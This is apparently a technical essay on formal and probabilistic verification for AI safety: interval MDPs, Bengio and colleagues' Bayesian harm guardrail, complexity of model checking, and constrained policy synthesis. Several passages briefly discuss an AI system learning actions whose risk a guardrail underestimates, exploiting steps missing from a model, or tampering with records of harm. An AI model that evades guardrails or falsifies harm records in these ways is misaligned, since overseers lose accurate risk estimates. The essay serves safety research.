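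Whether an interval MDP is stable depends on what the modeller knows before sampling. Bahmani and colleagues describe one method for systems whose dynamics are linear and known except for random noise, and the resulting interval MDP is stable. In another method they describe, the dynamics are unknown apart from a limit on how abruptly they can change, and the resulting interval MDP is not stable because some intervals include 0.

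Sampling can replace this knowledge only with a further assumption, such as the lower limit that Kueffner and colleagues mention on the probability of every possible step. If no possible step has a probability below 10⁻⁴, about 30,000 uses of "halt" without a failure would rule out a failure step with 95 per cent confidence. Without such a limit or prior knowledge of which steps are possible, a finite sample cannot exclude an arbitrarily unlikely step, and in general no statistical guarantee is possible about which states the system will eventually reach. An invariant about the real world must therefore rest on something other than test counts, such as the design of a mechanical lock or the text of a program.

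### Choices in place of probabilities

When nobody can estimate the probability of an outcome, the modeller can treat it as a choice by the environment, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose for human behaviour. They doubt that anyone could build a model of people that is both highly accurate and understandable, partly because such a model would be an artificial general intelligence.

For the plant, the modeller would remove the 0.01 probability that "continue" causes an accident and leave the outcome to the environment. The verdicts on the invariant would stay the same, but the bounds for the continuing policy would weaken. In the worst environment, continuing at the first warning causes an accident, which raises the accident probability from 0.00111 to 0.1 and the expected cost from 2.22 to 101.

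When the model includes people, this caution can make every useful policy fail verification. If a pedestrian may appear anywhere at any moment, a car can guarantee safety only by standing still. Assuming that pedestrians move at no more than three metres per second makes driving possible again, but the proof then depends on that limit. An assumption about what people can do is easier to justify than one about how often they do it, but a single person running faster than the limit violates it.

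An interval limits a value to a range, which is less strict than fixing it at a single number but stricter than leaving it unconstrained. Ammann wants the Safeguarded AI programme's models to allow for both Bayesian uncertainty, which assigns probabilities to the possibilities, and Knightian uncertainty, which does not. The programme also plans monitors that check during operation whether observations still fit the model.

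A monitor detects wrong numbers in the model more readily than steps missing from it. If the true value of *q* is 0.03 and the model has 0.01, it takes roughly 230 uses of "continue", and about seven accidents, before the observations favour the true value by 20 to 1. If the model omits a dangerous step, the first observation that contradicts the model may be the accident itself, unless there is an earlier warning sign.

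### Calibration and the effect of optimising

A well-calibrated model may still not be accurate enough. A model is calibrated when events to which it gives probability *p* occur in a fraction *p* of cases. This fraction is an average over the cases on which someone checked the model, so it can hide large errors in particular cases.

Suppose that at the plant, "continue" causes an accident with probability 0.001 after a cold warning and 0.091 after a hot one. In the past, nine warnings in ten were cold. A model that ignores temperature and always predicts 0.01 is perfectly calibrated on those warnings, since 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.091 = 0.01.

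An optimiser now finds that running the machine faster lowers the cost of each visit to Running from 1 to 0.9. Running faster also makes every warning hot, which the model doesn't represent. The model predicts an expected cost of 2.11 for fast running combined with continuing, down from 2.22, but the true cost is 11. The old records contain no evidence against the prediction because the cases that the new policy produces were rare in them.

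Selecting the policy with the lowest predicted cost tends to produce an underestimate, even if the model's errors are random and average zero. If 1,000 policies all have a true cost of 3, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the lowest predicted cost will be about 1.4. The predictions are right on average across all the policies, but the optimiser picks the one whose cost the model underestimates most.

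Probability intervals that are valid for all transitions at once protect against this. If every interval contains the true probability, each policy's worst-case expected cost is an upper limit on its true expected cost, even if an optimiser selected the policy for its low predicted cost. An invariant proof that covers all policies also holds for the one an optimiser selects, as long as the model includes every possible step. If the model omits a step, a system that learns in the real world can discover it, and may exploit it if doing so brings a reward.

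### How much data rare harms need

If harm has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 0.05 when *p* is about 3/*n*, so showing with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is below 10⁻⁶ takes about 3 million trials without harm, the figure given earlier. If harm occurs in one trial, the number needed rises to about 4.7 million.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing help from its test driver. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. By the same formula, confidence in that claim is only about 63 per cent; at 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit is three failures per million miles. They also point out that the inference holds only while conditions stay the same, and human drivers might, for instance, become more aggressive around such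 cars once they get used to them.

An expected-cost bound requires more data when the harm is more severe. To show that an accident costing a billion adds at most 1 to the expected cost, a tester must show that its probability is at most 10⁻⁹, which takes about 3 billion trials without a failure. A tester can need fewer trials with a model that splits the accident into more frequent events, each measured separately. The bound then also depends on the assumption that the model's structure is correct, for example that redundant components fail independently.

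### Bounding harm over many world models

Intervals describe uncertainty about the numbers in one model. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a collection of models, which they call theories. Each theory starts with a prior weight. After some observations, its posterior weight is proportional to its prior weight times the probability of those observations under that theory.

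They compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Averaging the members' forecasts can hide that member's warning. Acting on the most alarming forecast would be safe, but any far-fetched theory could then block every action. Their method uses only theories that are still plausible. It ranks all the theories by posterior weight and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm given by any of the remaining theories.

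For example, suppose three theories give the plant's *q* as 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, with posterior weights of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. The weighted average is 0.0127. With α = 0.05, the method drops the third theory and the bound is 0.03. With α = 0.005, it keeps all three and the bound is 0.1.

The guarantee is that if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true probability of harm never exceeds the bound for any action. The proof uses the fact that the inverse of the true theory's posterior weight is a supermartingale. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never drops below δ times its prior weight, which keeps it among the plausible theories. If the three theories for the plant started with equal weights, α = 0.005 would give a confidence of about 98 per cent, and α = 0.05 just under 85 per cent.

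This result does not require independent observations, which matters because an agent's actions influence what it sees next. For independent observations from a fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues prove that it is eventually enough to consider the single theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. They give no general formula for how many observations this takes, so a user cannot tell whether the bound already applies.

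The most demanding assumption is that the collection contains the true theory with a prior weight above zero. If no theory includes the possibility that "halt" fails, the bound on the probability of that failure is 0 until it happens. A very large collection is more likely to include the true theory, but each theory then has a smaller prior weight, so α has to be smaller too, which keeps more alarming theories under consideration.

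The experiments show this trade-off on a small scale. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten options whose rewards depend on ten unknown yes-or-no values, so there are 1,024 theories, one for each combination of values. A reward above a threshold triggers an explosion and ends the episode, so the most profitable options are also the most dangerous. A guardrail blocks every option whose estimated probability of harm is too high.

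Over 10,000 episodes per setting, a guardrail with α close to 0 blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. For values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averages over the theories. The theorem offers little help in choosing such a value, because with 1,024 equally weighted theories it guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001. For large α, the method usually underestimated the danger of options whose true probability of harm was 0.5.

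The blocking threshold also matters. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its threshold was a risk of 0.1 per action, because 25 actions in a row at that risk have a 0.93 probability of causing at least one explosion.

Bengio and colleagues list several problems with turning these results into a usable guardrail. Computing exact posterior weights is infeasible for realistic collections, so a neural network would have to approximate them, and the theorems do not cover its errors. An agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates. The records of harm may also be unreliable. As long as the records are accurate, a theory of when harm occurs and a theory of when someone records it make the same predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If someone then tampers with the records, the data will favour the wrong theory. Bengio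 and colleagues suggest counting tampering itself as harm, so that a cautious system avoids the first instance.

### Can a model of the open world be good enough?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to exclude certain bugs from the onboard software of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Their proofs did not cover the hardware or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only around 20 per cent of the risk.

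The gap is wider in biology. Dickson cites a 2022 simulation, among the most advanced of its time, that covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Predicting a new virus's effects on people this way would require simulating about 36 trillion cells for years. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing. Mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson therefore expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods, and none for most of the threats that matter.

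A comment published with the post objects that Dickson attacks a more ambitious plan than the one proposed. Nobody needs to simulate a human body to build a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That claim is an invariant about a machine that people design, and it needs no probabilities. The objection is fair, but the narrower claim protects against less, since the machine could still make a harmful sequence that is missing from the list of prohibited ones.

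Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the general criticism and gave three answers. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor. Second, if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, it must predict the world well, which suggests sufficiently accurate models are possible. Third, every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

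The first answer is right about the form of the guarantee. These researchers' definition accepts upper limits on a probability as well as the zero failure rates that Dickson says they hope to prove. A valid upper limit may still be too high to be useful, as the figure of 0.095 for 1,000 steps illustrates.

The second answer is less convincing. A system whose goal is to cause harm needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a verifier has to cover everything that might go wrong. The knowledge behind the plan may also be stored in a neural network that nobody can inspect.

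The third answer shows that testing and other alternatives have the same weakness. That is a good reason to write assumptions down, but it isn't evidence that anyone can make them accurate enough.

The two sides disagree less about physics than their tone suggests. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physical laws would not determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on the state of human cells. They propose to infer such facts cautiously from data, so the issues of sample size and prior weights discussed above apply here too. They also accept that one system may need rigorous models for its sensors and weaker ones for its interactions with people.

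The best evidence so far comes from the rigorous end of that range. Ammann points to seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew. The program text determines most of the steps such software can take, so engineers can obtain the support (the list of possible steps) without sampling. They have neither the support nor the probabilities for the effect of a chatbot's advice on its readers.

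## How much computation each guarantee needs

For a finite model, checking an invariant requires a graph search, while checking a bound on a probability or an expected cost requires solving a system of equations. Solving the equations is only moderately harder than the search when the model lists all its states. For some other models, checking an invariant still takes only a simple search, but no algorithm can check every probability bound.

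### Complexity classes

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time or memory they need grows with the length of the input in the worst case.

- P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, such as its square.
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
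- #P contains the problems of counting how many such proofs exist.
- PP contains the problems of deciding whether more than half of all candidate proofs are valid.
- PSPACE contains the problems that some algorithm solves with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME contains the problems that some algorithm solves in exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps for an input of length *n*.
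- A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every input, even with unlimited time and memory.

A problem is hard for a class if an efficient solution to it would give an efficient solution to every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Each of the classes P, NP, PP, PSPACE and EXPTIME contains the ones before it. Most researchers believe that all five differ, but the only proven difference is between P and EXPTIME. An EXPTIME-complete problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, and an NP-complete problem probably has none.

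The table compares checking an invariant or an event of probability 1 with checking a threshold on a probability.

| Model | Qualitative question | Quantitative question |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain or MDP with all states listed | P (linear time for an invariant) | P, also for expected costs |
| Markov chain written as a program | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| MDP written as a program | PSPACE-complete for an invariant under every policy | EXPTIME-complete |
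| Markov chain with an LTL formula | PSPACE-complete | exponential time in the formula, polynomial in the chain |
| MDP with an LTL formula | complete for doubly exponential time | doubly exponential time |
| Markov chain with a cost budget | P | PP-hard, in PSPACE |
| MDP with a cost budget | P, if every policy must stay within it | EXPTIME-complete |
| MDP whose state is only partly observable | P for an invariant under every policy; EXPTIME-complete for reaching a goal with probability 1 | undecidable |
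| Markov chain or MDP with unknown parameters | P if the support is fixed, otherwise mostly NP-complete | mostly as hard as solving polynomial inequalities |
| Recursive program with random steps | decidable | decidable |
| ReLU network | NP-complete | #P-hard |

### Models that list their states

Graph search checks an invariant in time proportional to the number of states and steps. Haase and Kiefer (2014) state in *The Odds of Staying on Budget* that checking whether every policy reaches a target with probability 1 takes quadratic time. Linear programming finds the lowest expected cost of an MDP in polynomial time. Junges and colleagues recall that the same holds for the lowest and highest probability of reaching a target.

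Polynomial time can still be much longer than linear time. If the number of states doubles, a graph search takes about twice as long, while solving linear equations by Gaussian elimination takes about eight times as long. Both remain feasible for models of moderate size, so the amount of computation is rarely a good reason to prefer an invariant for such models.

### Models written as programs

A program with *n* bits of memory can expand into 2ⁿ states, so a search that is linear in the number of states can be exponential in the length of the program.

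Checking an invariant of such a program is a PSPACE problem. An algorithm can look for a violation by guessing a path one step at a time, storing only the current state and the number of steps so far. By Savitch's theorem, an algorithm can do the same search without guessing, using roughly the square of that memory. The problem is also PSPACE-hard, because any computation with polynomially limited memory can be written as such a program, and whether it ever prints "yes" is a reachability question.

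For Markov chains, adding a threshold does not put the problem in a harder complexity class. A randomized machine can run the program while storing only the program's current state, and Haase and Kiefer use the known result that such machines can decide only problems in PSPACE.

For MDPs, the two questions have different complexity bounds. An invariant that must hold under every policy fails if a single path reaches a bad state, so checking it stays in PSPACE. A probability bound depends on the best or worst choice in up to 2ⁿ states at once. Expanding the program and solving the resulting linear program takes exponential time. No polynomial-time method exists, because Haase and Kiefer proved that budget questions on MDPs are EXPTIME-complete, and a short program can turn a budget question into ordinary reachability by keeping the running total in a counter.

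The advantage holds for invariants under every policy, but not for every qualitative question. Haase and Kiefer also prove that it is EXPTIME-complete to decide whether some policy can, with probability 1, gain a required benefit without exceeding a cost limit. Although the probability threshold is 1, the algorithm still has to find a policy.

### LTL formulas

Courcoubetis and Yannakakis measure the size of the model and the length of the formula separately, because programs tend to be large and specifications short. Their algorithm for checking that a Markov chain satisfies an LTL formula with probability 1 takes time linear in the size of the chain and exponential in the length of the formula. For an MDP, the time is quadratic in the size of the model and doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For a formula of length 10, the single exponential 2¹⁰ is 1,024, while the double exponential,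 2 to the power 2¹⁰, has 309 digits.

The first exponential comes from translating the formula into an automaton, which can have exponentially many states. This automaton is nondeterministic, so the right choice of next state may depend on what happens later in the run. In an MDP, later steps depend on random outcomes and on a policy that reacts to them, so the algorithm first converts the automaton into one with hardly any nondeterminism, which adds the second exponential.

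Computing probabilities adds little computation compared with handling the formula. For a Markov chain, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis compute the exact probability in time polynomial in the size of the chain and exponential in the size of the formula. For an MDP, a fully deterministic automaton has size doubly exponential in that of the formula, and linear programming on the combined graph of the MDP and automaton then gives the highest or lowest probability. An engineer can therefore save far more computation by simplifying the formula than by replacing a threshold with "probability 1". Invariants are the easiest case because their automaton needs only two states, "no violation yet" and "violated".

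### Why a budget is harder than an average

An expected cost is easier to compute than the probability that the cost stays within a budget. Suppose a factory has 40 machines, and each needs a repair this year with probability 0.5, independently of the others. If repairing machine *i* costs *kᵢ*, the expected total is half the sum of the *kᵢ*, which takes 39 additions and one division to compute.

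The probability that the total is at most *B* equals the number of sets of machines whose repairs together cost at most *B*, divided by 2⁴⁰, the total number of sets (about 1.1 trillion). The factory is only a Markov chain with 41 states in a row, but Haase and Kiefer use this type of counting problem to prove that the budget question is PP-hard even for chains without loops. Toda proved that if PP problems could be solved instantly, every problem in NP and the rest of the polynomial hierarchy could be solved in polynomial time.

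Computing an expected cost takes only one number per state, as in the plant's equation *E* = 1 + 0.1 *D*, because expectations add step by step and the average cost still to come does not depend on what the run has already spent. Whether a run stays within its budget does depend on past spending, so the algorithm needs a separate number for every combination of state and amount spent.

For the plant with a budget of 1,000, the table has at most 4 × 1,001 entries. Each extra digit in the budget makes the table ten times as large, so a 13-digit budget could require trillions of entries per state. The table may still be manageable if the costs are small whole numbers or the engineer can round them to the nearest thousand.

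The best action can therefore depend on past spending, as in Hahn and Hartmanns' example. In a smaller example from Haase and Kiefer, the budget is 5 and the first step costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. Two actions are then available. One always costs 3, and the other costs 1 or 6 with equal probability.

| Second step | Expected total cost | Probability of staying within 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fixed cost | 5 | 0.5 |
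| Always the gamble | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Fixed cost after 1, gamble after 3 | 5.25 | 0.75 |

Unlike the policy with the lowest expected cost, the policy that is best for the budget has to take the cost of the first step into account, even though the system is in the same state whatever that cost was.

Haase and Kiefer prove that the budget question is PSPACE-complete for MDPs without loops and EXPTIME-complete for MDPs in general. The EXPTIME-completeness proof uses combinations of limits, such as requiring the cost to equal an exact value, and they leave open whether the question is as hard with a single upper limit. For Markov chains with loops, they give a PSPACE algorithm. *Efficient Quantile Computation in Markov Chains via Counting Problems for Parikh Images* (Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey, 2016) improves that bound to the counting hierarchy, a family of classes that starts with PP and lies within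 PSPACE.

The budget question is easy again when the threshold is 1. Haase and Kiefer cite a polynomial-time method for finding the smallest budget that suffices with probability 1 under every policy, if there is one. Only the highest-cost path matters, so one maximum per state replaces the whole table. In the plant, this budget is 21 if the operator always halts, but no budget suffices if the operator always continues, because the run can pass through the loop any number of times.

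### When the policy cannot see the state

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the policy receives only observations that depend on the state, such as readings from an unreliable gauge. An invariant that must hold under every policy is as easy to check as in a fully observable MDP, because if a path leads to an accident, a policy that ignores its observations and chooses actions at random follows that path with positive probability. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) shows that deciding whether some policy can reach a target with positive probability is in a complexity class contained in P.

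Deciding whether some policy reaches a goal, or keeps an invariant, with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete. An algorithm can decide this by tracking the set of states the system might be in. A model with *n* states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, so the search is finite, though it can be long.

For a threshold, the algorithm must also track how likely each state is. Suppose a machine breaks down with probability 0.1 per step and nobody inspects it. From the first step on, the set of possible states stays "working or broken", but the probability that the machine still works falls from 0.9 to 0.81 to 0.729 and never repeats. The algorithm therefore can't search a finite list of probabilities, though this alone doesn't make the problem undecidable. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) reports that the quantitative problem is undecidable for general POMDPs, even when an approximate probability would be enough.

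A program that tries longer and longer plans will still eventually find a violation if there is one, because any policy that exceeds an accident limit of 0.002 does so within a finite number of steps. If no policy exceeds the limit, the program may run forever. A verifier for such systems can be sound and may succeed on many of them, but it cannot be complete.

Qualitative questions can be undecidable too. According to *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, it is decidable whether some policy visits a goal infinitely often with probability 1, but undecidable whether some policy does so with positive probability. Restricting the policies or the systems can make such questions decidable. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) proves that, when only finite-memory policies are considered, probability-1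 questions are EXPTIME-complete for a large family of requirements that includes all of LTL. *Revealing POMDPs* shows that even the quantitative question is in EXPTIME for systems whose exact state is revealed from time to time.

### Unknown parameters

Threshold questions about reaching a target become decidable if the size of the policy's memory is fixed in advance. Junges and colleagues explain that choosing such a policy is equivalent to choosing values for the variables in a parametric Markov chain, where variables replace some probabilities and the same variable can appear in several places.

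Whether the system reaches its target with probability 0 or 1 depends only on whether each parameter is 0, 1 or in between. With 20 parameters, there are up to 3²⁰ cases, or about 3.5 billion. Deciding whether some choice of values makes the system reach its target with probability 1 is NP-complete. If the engineer knows that no parameter is 0 or 1, the support is fixed and only one case remains, so the tool can set every parameter to 0.5 and run the ordinary graph algorithm.

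For other thresholds, the exact values matter. The earlier coin causes harm if it lands heads and then tails, so checking whether the probability of harm can reach 0.24 means solving *p*(1 − *p*) ≥ 0.24, where *p* is the probability of heads. Larger models lead to polynomial inequalities in many variables. Deciding whether such inequalities have a solution in real numbers is NP-hard and in PSPACE. Junges and colleagues prove that most quantitative questions about parametric models are exactly as hard as this problem, and that fixing the support generally does not make them easier. For a fixed number of parameters, the question is in P for Markov chains and in NP for MDPs, so an engineer who can describe all the uncertainty with two or three parameters has an easier problem to solve.

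### Recursion, where certainty depends on the numbers

In a finite model, whether an event has probability 1 depends only on which transitions have nonzero probability. With recursion, the values of those probabilities can also matter. A probabilistic pushdown system models a program whose procedures can call themselves. It has infinitely many states because the stack of unfinished calls has no size limit.

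Suppose a procedure calls itself twice with probability *p* and otherwise returns at once. Let *x* be the probability that it ever finishes. Then

*x* = (1 − *p*) + *p* *x*²,

and the smaller solution is the correct one. For *p* = 0.5 the procedure finishes with probability 1. For *p* = 0.51 the probability is 0.49/0.51, or about 0.96, although the possible steps are the same. Esparza, Kučera and Mayr (2006), in *Model Checking Probabilistic Pushdown Automata*, point out the same effect in a random walk that is certain to return to its starting point only if steps in both directions are equally likely.

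The qualitative and quantitative questions are both decidable for pushdown systems, for reachability and for the requirements that automata on infinite runs can express. The exact probabilities can be irrational. For example, a procedure that calls itself twice with probability 1/2, returns with probability 1/4 and otherwise hangs will finish with probability 1 − √½, or about 0.29. Comparing such numbers with a threshold is related to a well-known open problem, stated in *Zero-Reachability in Probabilistic Multi-Counter Automata* (2014): given whole numbers *d*₁, …, *dₙ* and *k*, is √*d*₁ + … + √*dₙ* at least *k*? Since 1976, nobody has been able to show whether this problem is in NP, because the sum can be extremely close to *k*.

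*Recursive Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2008) studies two-player games on recursive programs in which each procedure has a single exit. The qualitative and quantitative questions about whether the program finishes are both in PSPACE. Placing even the qualitative question in NP would solve the square-root problem. For recursive MDPs with LTL formulas, both questions are undecidable. Invariants are again the exception because they depend only on which steps exist.

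### Neural networks and the number of unsafe inputs

*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) cites an earlier proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a requirement made up of linear inequalities. A violating input is a short proof that one exists, but no comparably short proof is known for the opposite answer, that all inputs are safe.

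Counting the unsafe inputs is #P-hard. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* by translating logical formulas into neural networks. Each formula is made up of clauses and is true only if every clause is true. A clause is true if at least one of its variables or negated variables is true. In the corresponding network, one neuron per clause acts as an OR gate and a final neuron acts as an AND gate.

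Their proof uses binarized networks, whose weights and signals are only 1 or −1, but ReLU neurons can form the same gates if the inputs are 0 or 1. For the formula (*x*₁ ∨ *x*₂) ∧ (¬*x*₁ ∨ *x*₃), the network calculates

*c*₁ = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*c*₂ = 1 − max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₃)

*y* = max(0, *c*₁ + *c*₂ − 1).

The output is 1 if the formula is true and 0 otherwise. If 1 counts as unsafe, an unsafe input exists exactly when some input makes the formula true. Deciding whether a formula has such an input is the standard NP-complete problem. Four of the eight inputs give 1, so a random input is unsafe with probability 0.5. A tool that could compute this probability exactly for every network could count the solutions of every formula, which is the standard #P-complete problem.

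Approximation helps only if the error is absolute, as it is with random sampling. A relative error of, say, 10 per cent is much harder to guarantee, because an estimate within 10 per cent of 0 must be exactly 0, so it would show whether any unsafe input exists. Baluta and colleagues conclude that no efficient randomised method can provide such a guarantee for all networks unless NP problems are much easier than researchers believe. Their tool provides it by calling a SAT solver. The tool divides the solutions at random into small groups, lists all the solutions in one group and scales up the count. It solved 97.1 per cent of 1,056 test problems within 24 hours each, on binarized networks with up to 51,410 parameters.

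These classes describe networks that calculate with exact real numbers. For quantized networks, which round every value to a few bits, Henzinger and colleagues prove that exact verification is PSPACE-hard. Their proof uses neurons with exponentially many bits, which a network description can specify by writing the bit width as a short number. If every value has eight bits, a violating input is still a short proof that can be checked by running the network, so the result has little bearing on ordinary 8-bit networks. Henzinger and colleagues also describe a practical difficulty. Rounding splits each neuron's function into many small steps, which makes the linear programming methods that work well for exact ReLUs ineffective.

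### Worst cases and actual running times

A complexity class describes the hardest inputs and ignores constant factors, so it can be a poor predictor of which tool will finish first. Value iteration is often faster than linear programming, and SAT solvers regularly handle large industrial circuits even though SAT is NP-complete.

Verification often runs out of memory before it runs out of time. For a model with a billion numbered states, a graph search needs 125 megabytes to mark which states it has visited, at one bit per state. Interval iteration needs 16 gigabytes to store two double-precision bounds per state, and it must also store the steps and their probabilities or recompute them in every round.

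Compression widens this difference. Burch and colleagues used binary decision diagrams to search a circuit with about 10²⁹ states. This worked because each state is either in the set or not, so large regions can share one representation. The probability of an accident may differ slightly in almost every state, so much less can be shared. If a model's states fit a regular pattern, an invariant may therefore be provable even when the model is too large for its probabilities to be stored.

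Quantitative answers also become more expensive with every digit of precision, whereas an invariant has no precision to improve. The extra work depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Work for one more decimal digit |
|---|---|
| Interval iteration on the plant | about 2 more rounds |
| Interval iteration on the system with the slow loop | about 23 million more rounds |
| Repeated yes-or-no questions about a budget | 3 or 4 more questions |
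| Random simulation | 100 times as many runs |
| Halving the input ranges of a network with five inputs | up to about 10,000 times as many boxes |

The third row uses an observation by Haase and Kiefer that each answer halves the range in which the probability can lie. The last row follows from the geometry of the undecided boxes, which lie along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. With five inputs, this boundary has four dimensions, so making the boxes a tenth as wide reduces the undecided volume to a tenth but leaves 10⁴ times as many undecided boxes. The choice of precision should therefore depend on how far the true value is from the threshold. The limit of 0.002 on the plant's accident probability needed only 7 rounds, but a limit of 0.00111 would need more.

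### When to run the qualitative check first

On a finite model with all its states listed, the graph algorithms nearly always save more time than they take. Correct model checking requires them anyway, and each state they settle removes an unknown from the equations. If they settle 900,000 of a million states, the elimination method has a tenth as many unknowns and takes about a thousandth of the time. Sometimes they make the equations unnecessary, for example when no path leads to Accident.

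The benefit is greatest when the result can be reused. An engineer who updates the probabilities every month can keep last month's graph analysis as long as the support has not changed. One analysis also covers all parameter values of a parametric model with fixed support.

The benefit is small when almost every action has some chance of failure. If "halt" in the plant can fail, the graph algorithms settle only the two final states, and we still have to solve the equations for Running and Warning. Even then, the check takes little computation.

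For a neural network, the all-inputs check can take exponential time. It is still the better place to start if unsafe inputs are unlikely to exist, because a successful proof shows that their probability is 0 under every input distribution, so the engineer doesn't have to choose a distribution. If the network probably has a few unsafe inputs, it is better to start with the probability bounds, which can also prove that unsafe inputs exist. For a POMDP without a deadline, the qualitative check may also take exponential time, but unlike the quantitative check, it is guaranteed to finish.

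## Requirements that join hard constraints with cost bounds

The plant's owner wants no accidents and low costs, but no policy is best for both. Halting avoids every accident but has an expected cost of 3 per run, compared with 2.22 for continuing. The owner has to state how to combine the two aims before an algorithm can choose a policy. The table shows four ways to combine them, with an accident costing 1,000 as before.

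| Instruction | Computation | Resulting policy | Accident probability | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid accidents, then minimise cost | graph search, then lowest expected cost | always halt | 0 | 3 |
| Minimise cost with accident probability at most 0.0005 | one linear programme | continue at about 48% of warnings | 0.0005 | 2.65 |
| Minimise accident probability first, cost second | one linear programme per objective | always halt | 0 | 3 |
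| Minimise a single total that includes accidents | lowest expected cost | always continue | 0.00111 | 2.22 |

For a fixed policy, a combined requirement is no harder to verify than its parts, because the model checker analyses one Markov chain and checks each condition in turn. Combining the conditions adds difficulty when the task is to find one policy that meets them all.

To forbid accidents first, the algorithm deletes every action that could lead to Accident. It then deletes every action that could lead to a state with no actions left, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the plant, it deletes only "continue". Every remaining policy satisfies the invariant, so the algorithm can minimise cost without considering accidents again. If the probabilities are wrong, the chosen policy may cost more than necessary, but it still can't cause an accident. ARIA's 2024 thesis includes a probabilistic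 version of this idea, called shielding, in which a learning system never tries actions the verifier would reject.

### Finding a policy that meets several limits

For probability limits, Forejt and colleagues describe a linear programme whose variables are the expected number of times the policy takes each action. In the plant, let *r* be the expected number of visits to Running, *h* the expected uses of "halt" and *c* the expected uses of "continue". The programme is:

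minimise *r* + 20*h* + 10*c*

subject to *r* = 1 + 0.99*c*, *h* + *c* = 0.1*r*, 0.01*c* ≤ 0.0005, *h* ≥ 0 and *c* ≥ 0.

The first equation counts the initial visit to Running and the returns after "continue". The second holds because a tenth of these visits lead to a warning, and the operator answers each warning with one of the two actions. The accident probability equals the expected number of accidents, 0.01*c*, because a run can have at most one accident.

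The lowest-cost solution uses the whole risk allowance. It has *c* = 0.05, *r* = 1.0495, *h* = 0.05495 and a cost of 2.65. The policy continues at each warning with probability *c*/(*h* + *c*), or about 0.476.

A deterministic policy must halt at every warning to meet the accident limit. Halting ends the run, so a deterministic policy that ever continues must continue at the first warning. That alone causes an accident with probability 0.001, twice the limit. The best deterministic policy therefore has a cost of 3, even if it can remember the past.

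Excluding randomised policies can also make the search much harder. Suppose a run passes 40 machines, and the policy either repairs each one at a known cost or accepts a known expected harm. Choosing the cheapest set of repairs under a cap on total harm is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. The linear programme avoids this difficulty because it allows policies that repair a machine in only some of the runs.

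Randomised policies raise a question of fairness, however. The owner could get the same averages by drawing lots once before each run, with a 0.45 probability of continuing throughout and halting otherwise. The accident probability then meets the limit of 0.0005 only when averaged over the draw. In a run where the draw selects continuing, the people near the plant face an accident probability of 0.00111, more than twice the limit.

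### The Pareto curve and conflicting limits

Solving the programme for every possible accident limit *L* gives the plant's Pareto curve. It is a straight line from halting to continuing:

lowest expected cost = 3 − 703*L*, for *L* between 0 and 1/901.

The curve shows which limits conflict. For example, an accident limit of 0.0005 and a cost limit of 2.5 are each achievable, but no policy meets both. Under every policy, the expected cost plus 703 times the accident probability is at least 3, because this sum is the expected cost when an accident costs 1,703. But a policy that met both limits would have a sum of at most about 2.85.

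Forejt and colleagues extend the method to several LTL formulas at once. The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP and doubly exponential in the length of the requirement, as it is for a single formula. The resulting policy may need both randomness and memory. In one of their examples, the policy must take action *b*₁ at some point with probability at least 0.6 and take only *b*₂ with probability at least 0.3. Their policy chooses at random between the two actions until it reaches a certain state, and then always takes *b*₂. Each event can have probability 1 under some policy, but they cannot both occur, so no policy can meet thresholds of 0.6 and 0.5 together.

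Forejt and colleagues report that no algorithm can always decide whether a single policy can satisfy an entire nested PCTL formula. The problem becomes decidable if all thresholds are 0 or 1, although the policy may then need infinite memory. This favours the other format Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for safety specifications, a set of linear inequalities on reachability probabilities, which can be added directly to a linear programme.

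### Fixed limits and fixed prices

A weighted total adds a fixed cost for each accident, and the policy with the lowest expected total either always continues or always halts, depending on the size of that cost. At the break-even value of 1,703, all policies that choose between the two actions have the same expected total, including those that exceed the limit of 0.0005. No value makes the 48% policy better than all the others, so a weight cannot replace the limit here.

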